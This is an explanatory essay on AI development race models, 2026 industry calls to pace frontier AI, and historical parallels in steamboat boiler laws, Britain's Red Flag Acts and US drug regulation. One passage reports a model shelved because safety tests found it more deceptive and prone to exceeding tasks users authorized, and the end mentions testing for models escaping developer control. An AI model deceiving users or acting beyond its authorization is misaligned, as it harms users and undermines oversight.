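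The model also assumes that both sides agree on how dangerous AGI is, but AI developers disagree about this. If one thinks c is 10 and the other thinks it is 50, the first will break the truce, and the second, expecting this, will accelerate as well.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study companies that can speed up or slow down at any time. Safety research advances at a steady speed g, where 1 is the fastest that a company can develop AI. Once the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research, both companies face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. A company's profits grow at a rate α as its own technology improves and shrink at a rate β as its rival's does. The outcome depends on the "effective hazard", which is roughly the rate at which disasters would occur if both companies raced from the point where safety research had caught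 up:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies race, and a permanent truce is impossible.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, they may either race or keep a truce.
- Above (1 − g)α, a truce can last, but racing at full speed in all circumstances is no longer an equilibrium.

If g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. When both companies race instead of keeping pace with safety research, each one's profits grow by an extra 0.5, so both prefer to race if the hazard is below 0.5. A company that races against a rival that will never slow down gets extra growth of 1. If the hazard is above 1, a company with a lead would rather use some of its lead to stay safe for a while, even though its rival keeps going.

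In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader may slow down when risk is high, even without a promise from the other side, which cannot happen in Tan's model. This is because the leader's own progress creates the danger, so slowing down reduces it immediately. A company far ahead of its rivals may be in this position, but one that is level with them probably isn't.

In this model, a disaster matters to the companies only because it ends their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that a truce would be easier to sustain if companies bore any of society's losses. A hazard too small to make two companies cooperate could still be far larger than the public would accept.

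Secrecy makes a truce harder to keep. Companies use new models internally before releasing them, so a company that breaks a truce can build a lead before its rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh find that, at intermediate levels of risk, a truce can survive only if the rival notices soon enough. Tan agrees that monitoring would calm the early part of a race, but he thinks a developer that sees its rival about to win might still rush out an unsafe system. His concern depends on his assumption that the winner takes everything. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company that falls behind keeps earning money and can catch up.

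### The number of rivals and the size of their budgets

Most of a developer's decisions are about how to divide staff and computers between improving its models and making them safe. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model this choice in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, spending on speed raises a company's chance of building AGI first, and spending on safety lowers the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe. If more companies split the same total resources, each spends a larger share of its budget on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

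They also find that companies can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if there are fewer of them than a critical number. Above that number, they expect to lose but race anyway. Wioletta Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

The two-developer game can illustrate the critical number if we add players and lower D to 100. If n developers all deploy, each expects a payoff of 80/n − 20. Three developers expect to gain about 7 each, four expect to break even, and five expect to lose 4 each. The fifth still enters because it would expect to lose 20 if it stayed out. This model is much simpler than theirs because it has no safety budget, but the companies race at a loss for the same reason in both.

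In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, larger budgets always bring AGI sooner. They also make it safer when the number of companies is below the critical number, because companies can then afford to work on safety as well as speed, but more dangerous when it is above. Limiting access to computing power could therefore make AGI more dangerous if there are only a few developers. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. The researchers also see value in a cautious, publicly funded AGI project, which could make private companies more careful.

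This advice is hard to apply because the critical number of developers depends on how much AGI would be worth and how bad a catastrophe would be. Nobody knows whether today's handful of frontier developers is above or below it. The race models also leave out a drawback of having fewer competitors. Competition passes most of the benefit of new technology on to buyers, so a more concentrated industry might be safer but share less of its gains with the public.

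### What developers did in 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic said that leading developers and governments needed a way to slow or pause frontier development together, as Quartz (2026) reported. It warned that AI was speeding up AI research and might eventually design its own successors. On September 12, a few days after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about the race, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up, and that commercial incentives could drive "a race to the bottom".

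Musk, Altman and Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis all endorsed the essay within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Fudenberg and Koh also mention an open letter in which more than 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government to back international work on ways to slow AI development.

In the models, a developer can have reason both to call for a slowdown and to keep racing, so doing both is not necessarily hypocritical. In the game with D at 300, each developer expects −20 from the race and 0 if a rule stops both. Each would therefore welcome the rule, but would still deploy if there were no rule. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that companies may support regulation for this reason, even if they are not especially public-spirited.

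David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He said that if they refused, their appeals would look like a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control. But a developer in a prisoner's dilemma refuses to stop alone even if it sincerely fears disaster, so a refusal would not show that the appeals were insincere. Amodei had also said that American companies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China.

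The appeals are weak evidence of good intentions too. Even a developer that plans to deploy has a reason to praise restraint, because at either value of D it is better off if its rival waits. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race and questioned whether the industry should regulate itself. Anthropic would keep its lead if every company slowed down equally, whereas in the truce that Fudenberg and Koh describe, the leader holds back until its rival catches up. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggested a commercial motive, since spending billions on a race to build the most capable models may not be the best sales pitch.

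Actions that require a company to give something up are more informative. Altman said in September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Anthropic sold shares to the public two months later. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for AI legislation and described steps Anthropic had taken voluntarily towards them.

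OpenAI provided the clearest case of a developer holding back alone. Reuters reported on September 28, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorized.

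A strict prisoner's dilemma would not predict OpenAI's decision to give up a release while its rivals remained free to make theirs. The most likely explanation is that much of the harm would have fallen on OpenAI itself. Customers would have blamed the company for a model that deceived them or exceeded its instructions, and its rivals' releases would not have offset that loss. Waiting was probably also a small setback compared with losing a race to AGI. Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026) records that a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, so OpenAI went only weeks without a new flagship.

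The decision also delayed only a release, and OpenAI could continue developing more capable models in the meantime. It shows that a developer will accept a short delay to fix faults its customers would notice. A developer would have much less reason to delay a model that served customers well but slightly raised the risk of a worldwide disaster.

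## Steam power: American boiler laws and the British Red Flag Acts

Exploding steamboats led to the first federal safety laws in the United States. The first deadly boiler explosion came in 1816, and Congress passed laws in 1838, 1852 and 1871, each after a famous disaster. Britain restricted steam vehicles on its roads in 1865, while they were still a novelty. People cite the American history as a warning against regulating too late and the British history as a warning against regulating too early, but the evidence for the American lesson is much stronger.

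### Why owners ran boilers too hard

BackStory's *Segment from That Lawless Stream* mentions rumors that steamboats returned 200% a year to their investors. Profits like these drew more boats onto the rivers, and owners competed by running faster, through the night and later into the season. Fast boats attracted customers, and Bunk's *When Deadly Steamboat Races Enthralled America* reports that some passengers urged captains to race.

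Most steamboat boiler explosions happened at or near a dock. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994) explain in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* that on early boats the main drive shaft powered the pump that fed water to the boilers, so the pump stopped whenever the boat did. Captains kept the fires burning at landings anyway, because raising steam again took time. The water level fell, the fire heated bare metal, and the weakened boiler could burst.

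Unlike the neighbors of a smoky factory, passengers had a contract with the owner, so in principle they could have paid more for a safer boat. But they had no way to tell whether a boiler was safe. Many engineers couldn't tell either; some had trained for only three months. Boilers exploded even though captains often owned part of the boat and risked their own lives on it.

An owner whose boiler burst lost the boat, and by 1842 insurers had stopped covering that loss. Passengers' deaths cost the owner much less, because few families sued and, as Langlois and colleagues note, steamboat owners were typically judgment-proof. In the decision rule, both the chance of a lawsuit and W, the assets a court could reach, were small.

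### Fourteen years of failed bills

Congress first considered a boiler law in 1824, after the *Aetna* exploded in New York Harbor and killed 13 people, but was busy with other business and did not pass it. In February 1830 the *Helen McGregor* exploded at Memphis, killing about 60, and the House asked the Treasury to investigate. A bill of 1832 would have required regular pressure tests and made engineers keep the pump running at stops. The committee that wrote it doubted that Congress knew enough to regulate boilers, and the bill did not become law. President Andrew Jackson asked for a law in 1833, also without success.

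Some states passed laws sooner, starting with Alabama in 1826, but these laws did little because most steamboats crossed state lines. Mashaw (2008) cites a federal court that refused to apply Louisiana's rules to a boat whose route ran through ten states.

As part of its investigation into boiler explosions, the Treasury gave about $1,500 to the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for mechanics and inventors. Historians consider this the first federal grant for scientific research. Engineers at the time disagreed about why boilers burst. Some thought water inside an overheated boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, which then exploded. Others thought water pumped into a very hot boiler flashed into steam and burst it.

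The Institute's team built two small test boilers, one of them glass, and blew up others in a quarry outside the city. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* describes the results. The team found that adding water to an overheated boiler lowered the pressure instead of raising it, and that a slow rise in pressure could burst a boiler as violently as a sudden one. It also found that repeated heating and cooling weakened metal that water did not cover, and it disproved the hydrogen theory.

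In 1836 the Institute sent Congress its findings with a draft law of 20 sections. The draft would have required inspectors to test every boiler at three times its normal pressure and set a minimum thickness for the metal. Congress ignored the draft. The report appeared in the Institute's journal, but only 500 other copies were printed, so few people on the rivers read it.

### The 1838 Act

In January 1838, at President Martin Van Buren's urging, the Senate passed a weaker bill, but the House would not take it up. The steamboat *Moselle* held the speed record from Cincinnati to St. Louis. On April 25, all four of its boilers exploded just after it left the riverbank near Cincinnati, killing about 150 people. Congress passed the *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* 73 days later.

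The *Moselle* disaster was a focusing event, a sudden, visible harm that puts a problem on the political agenda, and it probably explains why the House acted that summer. The *Aetna* and *Helen McGregor* disasters had also shocked the public but led only to failed bills and a research grant. By 1838, however, a bill had already passed one chamber and had the president's support, so the *Moselle* seems to have affected the timing of the law more than its contents.

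The Act required inspectors to certify that boilers were "sound and fit for use", but it did not define that phrase or require any test. Owners had to have their boilers inspected every six months and their hulls every year. Captains had to open the safety valve whenever the boat stopped. A crew member whose negligence killed someone was guilty of manslaughter and faced up to ten years' hard labor. In a lawsuit, the court would presume that negligence had caused an explosion unless the owner could show otherwise.

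The inspections quickly became a formality. Federal judges appointed the inspectors, often knowing little about boilers or the applicants. Inspectors earned only the $5 that an owner paid for each certificate, and owners could choose an inspector from any district along their route, so strict inspectors lost business to lenient ones.

The threat of punishment worked no better. Mashaw reports that prosecutors brought only 18 cases in the law's first ten years. Nine ended in convictions, and six of those convicted later had their penalties reduced or canceled. Juries would not convict a captain of manslaughter for ordinary carelessness.

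The presumption of negligence may even have done harm. Edmund Burke, the Commissioner of Patents, told the Senate in 1848 that it was said to have driven many respectable owners out of the business and left it in "hands less responsible". The judgment-proof problem would predict this, since only owners with money to lose had reason to leave. But Burke's claim was hearsay, and so few people sued that the effect may have been small.

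### The 1852 Act

On July 28, 1852, the *Henry Clay* caught fire on the Hudson River after racing another steamboat. The *Henry Clay* carried about 500 passengers and two lifeboats, and at least 70 people died. Congress passed a new Steamboat Act 33 days later. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a student note in the Washington University Law Review, describes Congress as acting under pressure and in great haste. The note uses this history to criticize a vetoed California AI bill.

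Although the vote may have been hasty, most of the technical rules came from the Franklin Institute's draft of 1836, and a Senate committee had recommended many of them in 1840. *A Bill To amend an act*, from January 1844, would have set qualifications for engineers, and *A Bill Supplementary to an act, approved July seventh*, from February 1848, dealt with inspections. Besides the recent *Henry Clay* disaster, boiler explosions killed about 240 people on the western rivers in 1852.

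The 1838 law had 13 sections and the new one had 43. Its main requirements were:

- Inspectors tested each boiler every year by filling it with water at one and a half times its working pressure, which could never exceed 110 pounds per square inch. Water hardly compresses, so a weak boiler would usually leak during the test instead of exploding.
- Manufacturers stamped boiler plates with the quality of the iron, and each boiler had two safety valves, one of them locked so that the crew could not tamper with it.
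- Pilots and engineers needed a license, which inspectors could take away.
- Inspectors received a salary, and an owner whom one district had ordered to make repairs could not escape the order by going to another.

Nine supervising inspectors ran the system. They met at least once a year, heard appeals and wrote further rules. They wrote most of the first rules before the law took effect on January 1, 1853. Within a year they had also required spark arresters on wood-burning boats and a notice in each cabin explaining where to find the life preservers. In March 1853, inspectors in Cincinnati suspended pilots who had collided in fog after failing to sound their bells and whistles often enough.

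In December 1852, Scientific American's *Action against the New Steamboat Law* criticized a petition to Congress as a disguised attempt to repeal the law. But shipowners also benefited from the law, because Congress agreed to drop the presumption of negligence. The supervising inspectors soon reported that many former opponents had become supporters and that insurers preferred inspected boats. The inspectors were judging their own work, but some owners of exempt boats also asked for inspections.

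### Did the 1852 Act save lives?

The Treasury reported 1,571 deaths on the western rivers in the five years before the Act and 315 in the five years after it, a fall of about 80%. Mashaw warns that the earlier number came from newspapers, which exaggerated. In the late 1850s, newspapers reported nearly twice as many deaths as the inspectors did. If the earlier figure was also double the true number, deaths fell by about 60%.

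Langlois and colleagues use better data. They corrected the record of explosions from shipping directories and divided it by the distance that passengers and crew traveled. Combining their yearly rates with their mileage estimates gives these totals for the western rivers:

| | Explosions | Deaths | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1831–38 | 63 | 735 | 246 |
| 1839–52 | 151 | 1,557 | 92 |
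| 1853–60 | 47 | 578 | 28 |

Steamboat travel was becoming safer long before 1852, but the public could easily have missed this because traffic was growing so fast. There were 14 explosions in 1838 and 16 in 1852, but the total distance people traveled more than tripled. By 1852, steamboat explosions killed roughly as many people per mile traveled as American car accidents did in the 1920s and 1930s. The historian Louis Hunter thought that legislators responded less to statistics than to the shock of disasters close to home.

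Langlois and colleagues found that the 1838 Act had no statistically significant effect once they allowed for the existing downward trend, although the table shows the death rate falling by more than half after the Act passed. The explosion rate did drop sharply between 1838 and 1839, so the Act may have done a little good at first, but its inspections seem too weak to have caused a large improvement.

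The case for the 1852 Act is much stronger. Explosions fell from 16 in 1852 to 5 in 1853, the first year of the new inspections. If the earlier trend had continued, there would have been about 130 explosions from 1853 to 1860, but there were 47. At roughly 12 deaths per explosion, the difference is about 1,000 lives.

Better equipment is the main rival explanation for the drop. In the years just before 1852, many boats installed a "doctor pump", which kept water flowing to the boilers while the boat was docked. Glass water gauges also became practical around 1850. But these improvements spread gradually, and the drop was sudden. When Langlois and colleagues tested 1850 and 1848 as starting dates instead, the effect was no longer significant. They accept that something else could have changed at the same time as the law. The estimate of 130 explosions is also uncertain, because it extends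 a trend from 27 years of data by another eight years.

Historians disagree about which part of the Act mattered most. Langlois and colleagues emphasize the pressure test. Mashaw credits the permanent inspectors, who could refuse licenses and learn from each year's accidents. He points out that France's technical rules had been stricter since 1823. Congress had also halved the test pressure recommended by the Franklin Institute, apparently for no scientific reason. The two explanations complement each other, because a pressure test is of little use if the owner can choose an inspector who won't carry it out.

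Langlois and colleagues also suggest that federal research on boilers may have saved more lives than regulation did. Their statistics do not measure the effect of research, so this is mostly a guess. Boatmen knew little of the Institute's findings until 1849, when the government printed 10,000 copies of a report summarizing them. The research probably did more by giving Congress something definite to require in the 1852 Act than by informing boatmen directly.

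### The 1871 Act

The *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi near Memphis on April 27, 1865. It was carrying more than 2,400 people, most of them Union soldiers returning from Confederate prison camps, and over 1,700 died, according to the student note. *Steamboat Act of 1852*, an encyclopedia entry, puts the toll at more than 1,500. On either count it was the deadliest steamboat disaster, but Congress took nearly six years to respond, compared with 33 days after the *Henry Clay*. The *Sultana* may have attracted less attention because it sank less than two weeks after President Lincoln's murder, as the Civil War was ending.

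The boat had a badly repaired boiler and carried far more people than it was built for. The 1852 Act already covered both dangers by requiring inspectors to check boilers and certify how many passengers a vessel could carry, and the supervising inspectors had written rules on passenger space. The disaster was a failure of enforcement, which the student note attributes to corruption and to leaving too much to local officials.

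The Act of 1871 therefore focused on who ran the system. Until then, the nine supervising inspectors had no superior with authority over their rules. Congress put the Steamboat Inspection Service under a single supervising inspector-general, who answered to the Treasury Secretary. According to *Title 52 Steam Vessels*, a later compilation of the law, the inspector-general's duties included receiving all the inspectors' reports and checking their accounts. The Act also required masters and other officers to hold licenses, and it applied fire precautions to freight boats as well as passenger boats.

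It is harder to tell whether this worked, because the figures compiled by Langlois and colleagues stop in 1860, before the *Sultana*. The student note's claim that central control made further major reform unnecessary is too generous. After the *General Slocum* disaster of 1904, the president ordered a "searching investigation" of the whole inspection service and asked Congress to change the law, according to a report on the U.S. Coast Guard's website. The Coast Guard later took over the service's work.

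### Britain's Red Flag Acts

Steam vehicles were unfamiliar on British roads in the early 1860s. The largest were traction engines weighing 12 to 14 tons, which could block narrow lanes and frighten horses. They often endangered riders and pedestrians who had no dealings with the vehicle's owner, so they were a clearer case of an externality than steamboats. Some fatal accidents had happened before Parliament debated the subject in 1865. One member argued in the debate that well-bred horses would stay calm but "low bred horses" would take fright.

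The Locomotive Act of 1865 tightened a law of 1861, limiting steam vehicles to four miles an hour on open roads and two in towns, which is slower than most people walk. Each vehicle needed a crew of three, and somebody had to walk at least 60 yards ahead of it with a red flag. Offenders could be fined £10, a large sum at the time. The student note reports that the horse-carriage trade and the railways, which stood to lose customers, lobbied for strict limits.

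The Act applied the same rules to traction engines and light cars. In the 1880s, inventors began to build small petrol vehicles that weighed about a ton and were much easier to control than traction engines. In Britain, these vehicles still had to follow a pedestrian at walking pace. Farmers, engineers and sportsmen had mocked the rules since the 1870s, but Parliament did not drop the walking attendant for cars until 1896, when it also raised the speed limit to 14 miles an hour. Motorists celebrated with a drive from London to Brighton, which they called the Emancipation Run.

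Critics have long said that the Act deprived Britain of an early lead in making cars and let France, Germany and the United States overtake it. The student note repeats this claim and puts the delay at three decades, but it gives no figures for lost sales, abandoned projects or companies that moved abroad. Three decades is surely too long, because nobody was selling light petrol cars for the first 20 years or so of that period, and the law could have held them back for only about ten. The petrol car was also a German invention, so British manufacturers would have started behind anyway.

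The Act may, however, have discouraged British engineers from trying to build lighter steam vehicles in the 1860s and 1870s. Projects that nobody started leave no record, so the harm could be larger than the number of failed companies suggests. The Act must have done some harm, because a car limited to walking pace is almost useless, but we don't know how much it contributed to Britain's later position.

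It is also unknown how many accidents the Act prevented. Its limit of two miles an hour very likely prevented some, and a low limit was reasonable for a 14-ton engine in a crowded street. Parliament's mistake was to keep the same rule for 31 years while the vehicles changed. American lawmakers made technical errors too. The 1838 Act required iron rods or chains instead of rope to connect a boat's wheel to its rudder, which made boats so hard to steer that Congress dropped the rule in 1843. Steamboats were already a large industry, so their owners could complain. In Britain in 1865, the railways and carriage makers were well established, but the people who would later build and buy cars had no reason yet to lobby Parliament.

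## Medicines: the American drug laws of 1906, 1938 and 1962

Federal inspectors tested the boilers of American steamboats every year from 1852, but medicines had no comparable check until 1938. Congress regulated medicines in 1906, 1938 and 1962, and each law moved more of the burden of proof from the government to the seller. The 1938 and 1962 laws both followed disasters, and economists still argue about whether the 1962 law did more harm than good.

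### The 1906 Act and its limits

The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 required honest labels. Emilia Javorsky's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* recounts that in 1916 government chemists tested Clark Stanley's Snake Oil Liniment and found mostly mineral oil, and Stanley paid a $20 fine.

The 1906 Act did not require sellers to show that a medicine was safe or that it worked. In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that the Act covered false statements about a drug's contents but not about its effects. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* explains that sellers could therefore keep promising to cure cancer, as long as they listed the ingredients accurately. A later amendment covered such promises only if the government could prove that the seller intended to defraud buyers. Officials usually acted after a product was on sale, and they had to prove that it was harmful.

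### Elixir Sulfanilamide

Sulfanilamide was an effective treatment for streptococcal infections, and patients had taken it safely as tablets and powder. In 1937 a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers wanted a liquid version. The company's chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a chemical used as antifreeze. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) reports that the company's laboratory checked the mixture's flavor, appearance and smell, but not its toxicity. Medical journals had already reported that diethylene glycol could damage the kidneys, and a few simple animal tests would have shown the danger.

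Massengill made 240 gallons and began shipping them in September. The elixir killed 107 people, many of them children, according to *Time Line*, a chronology of American drug regulation. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent nearly all of its 239 field inspectors and chemists to find the remaining elixir, and with local officials they recovered all but about six gallons. *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*, in The Scientist, says the search saved as many as 4,000 lives, which is consistent with six gallons having killed 107 people.

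The FDA could seize the bottles only because "elixir" meant a solution in alcohol, and this one contained none. If Massengill had called it a "solution", Ballentine writes, the agency would have had no legal power to recover it. The company's owner later pleaded guilty to adulteration as well as misbranding and paid a fine of $9,300, according to the court notice in the National Library of Medicine's *Adulteration and misbranding of Elixir Sulfanilamide*. But selling an untested or poisonous medicine was not a crime in itself.

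EBSCO's *Elixir sulfanilamide scandal* adds that Massengill paid more than half a million dollars in claims, or roughly $4,700 for each death. The company was therefore not judgment-proof, at least for claims of that size. The threat of lawsuits failed to prevent the deaths because nobody at the company had looked for the danger. On Shavell's reasoning, safety rules can do better than liability in such a case.

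### The 1938 Act

Congress had been arguing about a replacement for the 1906 Act for nearly five years. By 1937 the two sides had settled most of their differences, but the bill had stalled. The deaths got it moving again, and Congress added a section on new drugs to prevent another such case.

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required a company to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe for its stated use before selling it. If the FDA did not object within 60 days, the company could start selling the drug. PharmTech reports that the agency received more than 1,200 applications in the first year. The FDA could not demand proof that a drug worked, and companies could give unapproved drugs to doctors for "investigational" use with almost no supervision.

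### Thalidomide

The German company Chemie Grünenthal sold thalidomide as a sedative with supposedly no side effects, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. Its American partner, Richardson-Merrell, applied to the FDA to sell it in September 1960, according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026). The application went to Kelsey, a pharmacologist and doctor in her first month at the agency. If she didn't object within 60 days, the drug would go on sale. At least one other drug had reached the market this way, according to Smithsonian Magazine.

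Kelsey found that the evidence of safety was mostly doctors' testimonials. Reports of nerve damage in long-term users added to her doubts. Richardson-Merrell sent more material and visited dozens of times, but she kept asking for proper studies. About a year later, researchers in Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to severe birth defects.

Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 children in 46 countries. Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA* gives an estimate of 17 children in the United States, where some mothers had obtained the drug overseas and others had received samples from their doctors. Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis* reports that about 1,200 American doctors received more than 2.5 million "experimental" tablets. About 20,000 patients took them, including 624 women reported as pregnant, and ten babies were born with deformities as a result. Doctors had no legal duty to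 tell patients that the drug was experimental.

Kelsey had not rejected thalidomide, although people often say she did. The Cato Institute (2024) points out that she was still reviewing the drug when the harm came to light, and that the FDA might eventually have approved it. Her delay protected Americans partly because patients elsewhere were already taking thalidomide, so the damage appeared there first. If every country had waited, the danger would have emerged during the extra year only if somebody had run better tests.

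### How Kefauver's bill became law

Senator Estes Kefauver began holding hearings on the drug industry in 1959, at first about prices and marketing. Witnesses alleged that companies patented minor variations on existing drugs and sold them at high prices by exaggerating what they could do. Kefauver wanted companies to prove their claims, but his bill was stuck in Congress. In July 1962 the press reported Kelsey's role in keeping thalidomide off the market, and public support for stricter rules grew. President John F. Kennedy signed the amendments on October 10 (*Keeping watch*, University of Chicago Magazine).

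In both 1938 and 1962, a bill was ready before the scandal and an agency existed to carry it out, which probably explains much of why Congress acted so quickly. After the *Aetna* steamboat explosion of 1824, Congress had neither a bill ready nor an agency to carry it out, and it passed no law. Kelsey's authority to hold up thalidomide came from the 1938 law, which Congress passed after the elixir deaths.

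But a bill written for one problem may not suit the next. The best-known part of the 1962 law required companies to prove that drugs worked, which was Kefauver's original concern. Thalidomide did work as a sedative, but it was dangerous. Drug researchers quoted by the Cato Institute argue that the law would not have kept it off the American market. The new controls on experimental drugs dealt more directly with what had gone wrong in the United States. Companies now needed the FDA's permission before testing a drug on people, and patients had to give their consent.

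The amendments also ended automatic approval, so a drug stayed off the market until the FDA made a decision:

| Law | What the seller had to show before sale | If the government did nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1906 | Nothing | The drug stayed on sale |
| 1938 | That the drug was safe for its stated use | The drug went on sale after 60 days |
| 1962 | That it was safe and worked for its stated use | The drug stayed off the market |

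### Peltzman's estimate of the cost

Drug companies had to produce more and more documentation as proof. Seidman reports that the drug company Parke-Davis submitted 27 pages for a new product in 1938, 12,370 pages for a contraceptive in 1962 and about 72,000 pages for an anesthetic in 1968.

Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, counted new drugs containing a chemical that nobody had sold before. American companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962, but 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

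To estimate what would have happened without the amendments, Peltzman fitted an equation to the years 1948–1962:

new drugs in a year = a + bX + cP − kN.

X measures how many prescriptions pharmacies had recently sold, P measures recent spending on doctors, and N is the number of new drugs that companies had already introduced. A growing market encourages companies to develop more drugs, while a large stock of drugs leaves fewer needs unmet. The equation explained 80% of the variation from year to year, including a fall from 63 new drugs in 1959 to 27 just before the amendments. It predicted about 41 a year after 1962. The actual number was 25 a year lower, and Peltzman attributed the whole shortfall to the new law.

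Losing these drugs would not matter if they were useless. Peltzman reasoned that if companies had been fooling doctors before 1962, doctors would have dropped the drugs once they had experience with them. But new drugs from 1960–62 had the same share of prescriptions in their categories after four years as after one, 8.3%.

He estimated that patients lost $300–400 million a year in benefits from drugs that never appeared and another $50 million from reduced price competition, while saving at most about $140 million by not buying useless drugs. He compared the overall effect to a tax of 5–10% on the $5 billion that Americans spent on drugs each year.

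### Was the law to blame?

The equation contains only demand and the existing stock of drugs, so anything else that changed around 1962 looks like an effect of the law. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, by Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, lists several other possible causes. Companies may already have found the easiest drugs, thalidomide may have made doctors and companies more cautious, and better science had made safety testing more thorough and expensive.

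These causes should also have affected Britain, which did not require formal proof that drugs worked until 1971. Grabowski and colleagues therefore compared how many new drugs each country's industry discovered per dollar of research. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number fell to about a sixth of its earlier level in the United States and about a third in Britain. Using a statistical model, they estimated that the 1962 amendments multiplied the cost of developing a new drug by about 2.3. This is probably an underestimate, because British companies also sold drugs in America and had to meet its rules. The law seems to have caused a large part of the American decline, but not the whole decline that Peltzman attributed to it.

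The FDA replied that the number of important new drugs had hardly changed, so Americans had lost only minor ones. Peltzman answered that the agency's choice of "important" drugs was subjective, and that an unpublished version of the agency's own list showed a significant fall in their number.

His finding that useless drugs cost patients little is less secure. It assumes that doctors can tell from experience whether a drug works, but many patients recover without treatment, and one doctor's practice is not a controlled experiment. The 1962 law required the FDA to re-examine the drugs it had approved only for safety, more than 3,400 of them according to FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)*. The FDA eventually judged about a third of the new drugs approved between 1938 and 1962 to be ineffective. Peltzman's estimate covered only drugs with new ingredients, whereas the review also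 included combinations of old ones, so the results don't directly contradict each other. But the review makes it likely that he underestimated the waste.

The 1973 paper also leaves out safety. Peltzman tried to include it in a separate study and concluded that society should accept more risk of another thalidomide in return for faster cures. Seidman calls that analysis highly speculative, because nobody knows how many disasters the law prevented. *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021) found that faster approval of vaccines in 2020 had very large benefits. Mulligan also argues that a full accounting must include the unsafe treatments outside the FDA's control that people use while waiting for an approved drug.

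### Approving a harmful drug or delaying a useful one

The public is much more likely to notice when a drug regulator approves a harmful drug than when it delays or rejects a useful one. Parents of a child harmed by an approved drug know whom to blame, but a patient who dies while the FDA is still studying a useful drug may never have heard of it. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the 1970s, said the agency could not find a single congressional hearing into its failure to approve a drug, though hearings criticizing approvals were too frequent to count.

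Suppose a new drug would save 100 lives a month but has a 1% chance of a hidden defect that would kill 10,000 people. Six more months of testing would certainly find the defect. About 600 people would die waiting for the drug, and the tests would prevent 100 deaths on average, so the FDA should approve the drug now. An official who expects blame only for deaths from approved drugs would order the tests anyway. This official counts all of the harm, unlike the company in the decision rule, but leaves out most of the gain to others.

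The FDA approved no new heart or circulation drugs between 1968 and 1972. Its staff told Seidman that one official with the power to block approvals distrusted drug companies and thought there were already enough drugs on the market. The agency later removed the bottleneck.

### An FDA for AI

Javorsky, a physician and scientist at the Future of Life Institute, proposes a similar agency for AI. The institute is a nonprofit that called for a six-month pause in frontier AI development in 2023. Under the proposal, developers would have to show that a frontier model was safe before releasing it. The agency could inspect the model and audit the company, and developers would have to report any harm that appeared later, as drug companies do. The vetoed California bill would have required developers to assess risks but not to wait for government approval. US Senate drafts have since included a power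 for the government to block models.

Javorsky argues that drug companies once had little reason to pay for safety tests that their competitors skipped, and that the FDA solved this by requiring every company to test. Requiring licenses for AI could similarly help developers that want to slow down but will not do so alone. She also points out that AI is harder to recall than a drug. Inspectors recovered nearly all of the elixir, but nobody can collect every copy of a model that users have downloaded.

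She acknowledges that drug approval has drawbacks. From 1950 to 2010, the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, fell about eightyfold, and she blames part of the fall on regulators' growing fear of risk. The expense of approval also leaves many small drug companies dependent on large ones, and small AI companies already depend on large ones for computing power.

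The greatest difficulty is that a general-purpose model has no single intended use to test. FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962* explains that a company must show that its drug works "for the marketed indication", meaning a particular condition. A trial can then compare patients with that condition who receive the drug with those who do not. A single AI model may write software, answer medical questions and draft contracts, and users will find purposes that its developer never considered, so no agency could run a trial for each one.

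An AI agency could instead test for particular dangers, such as whether a model helps people make biological weapons or escapes its developer's control. These tests make sense whatever the model is for, and buyers can often judge for themselves whether it is useful. But the tests would miss any danger nobody had thought of.

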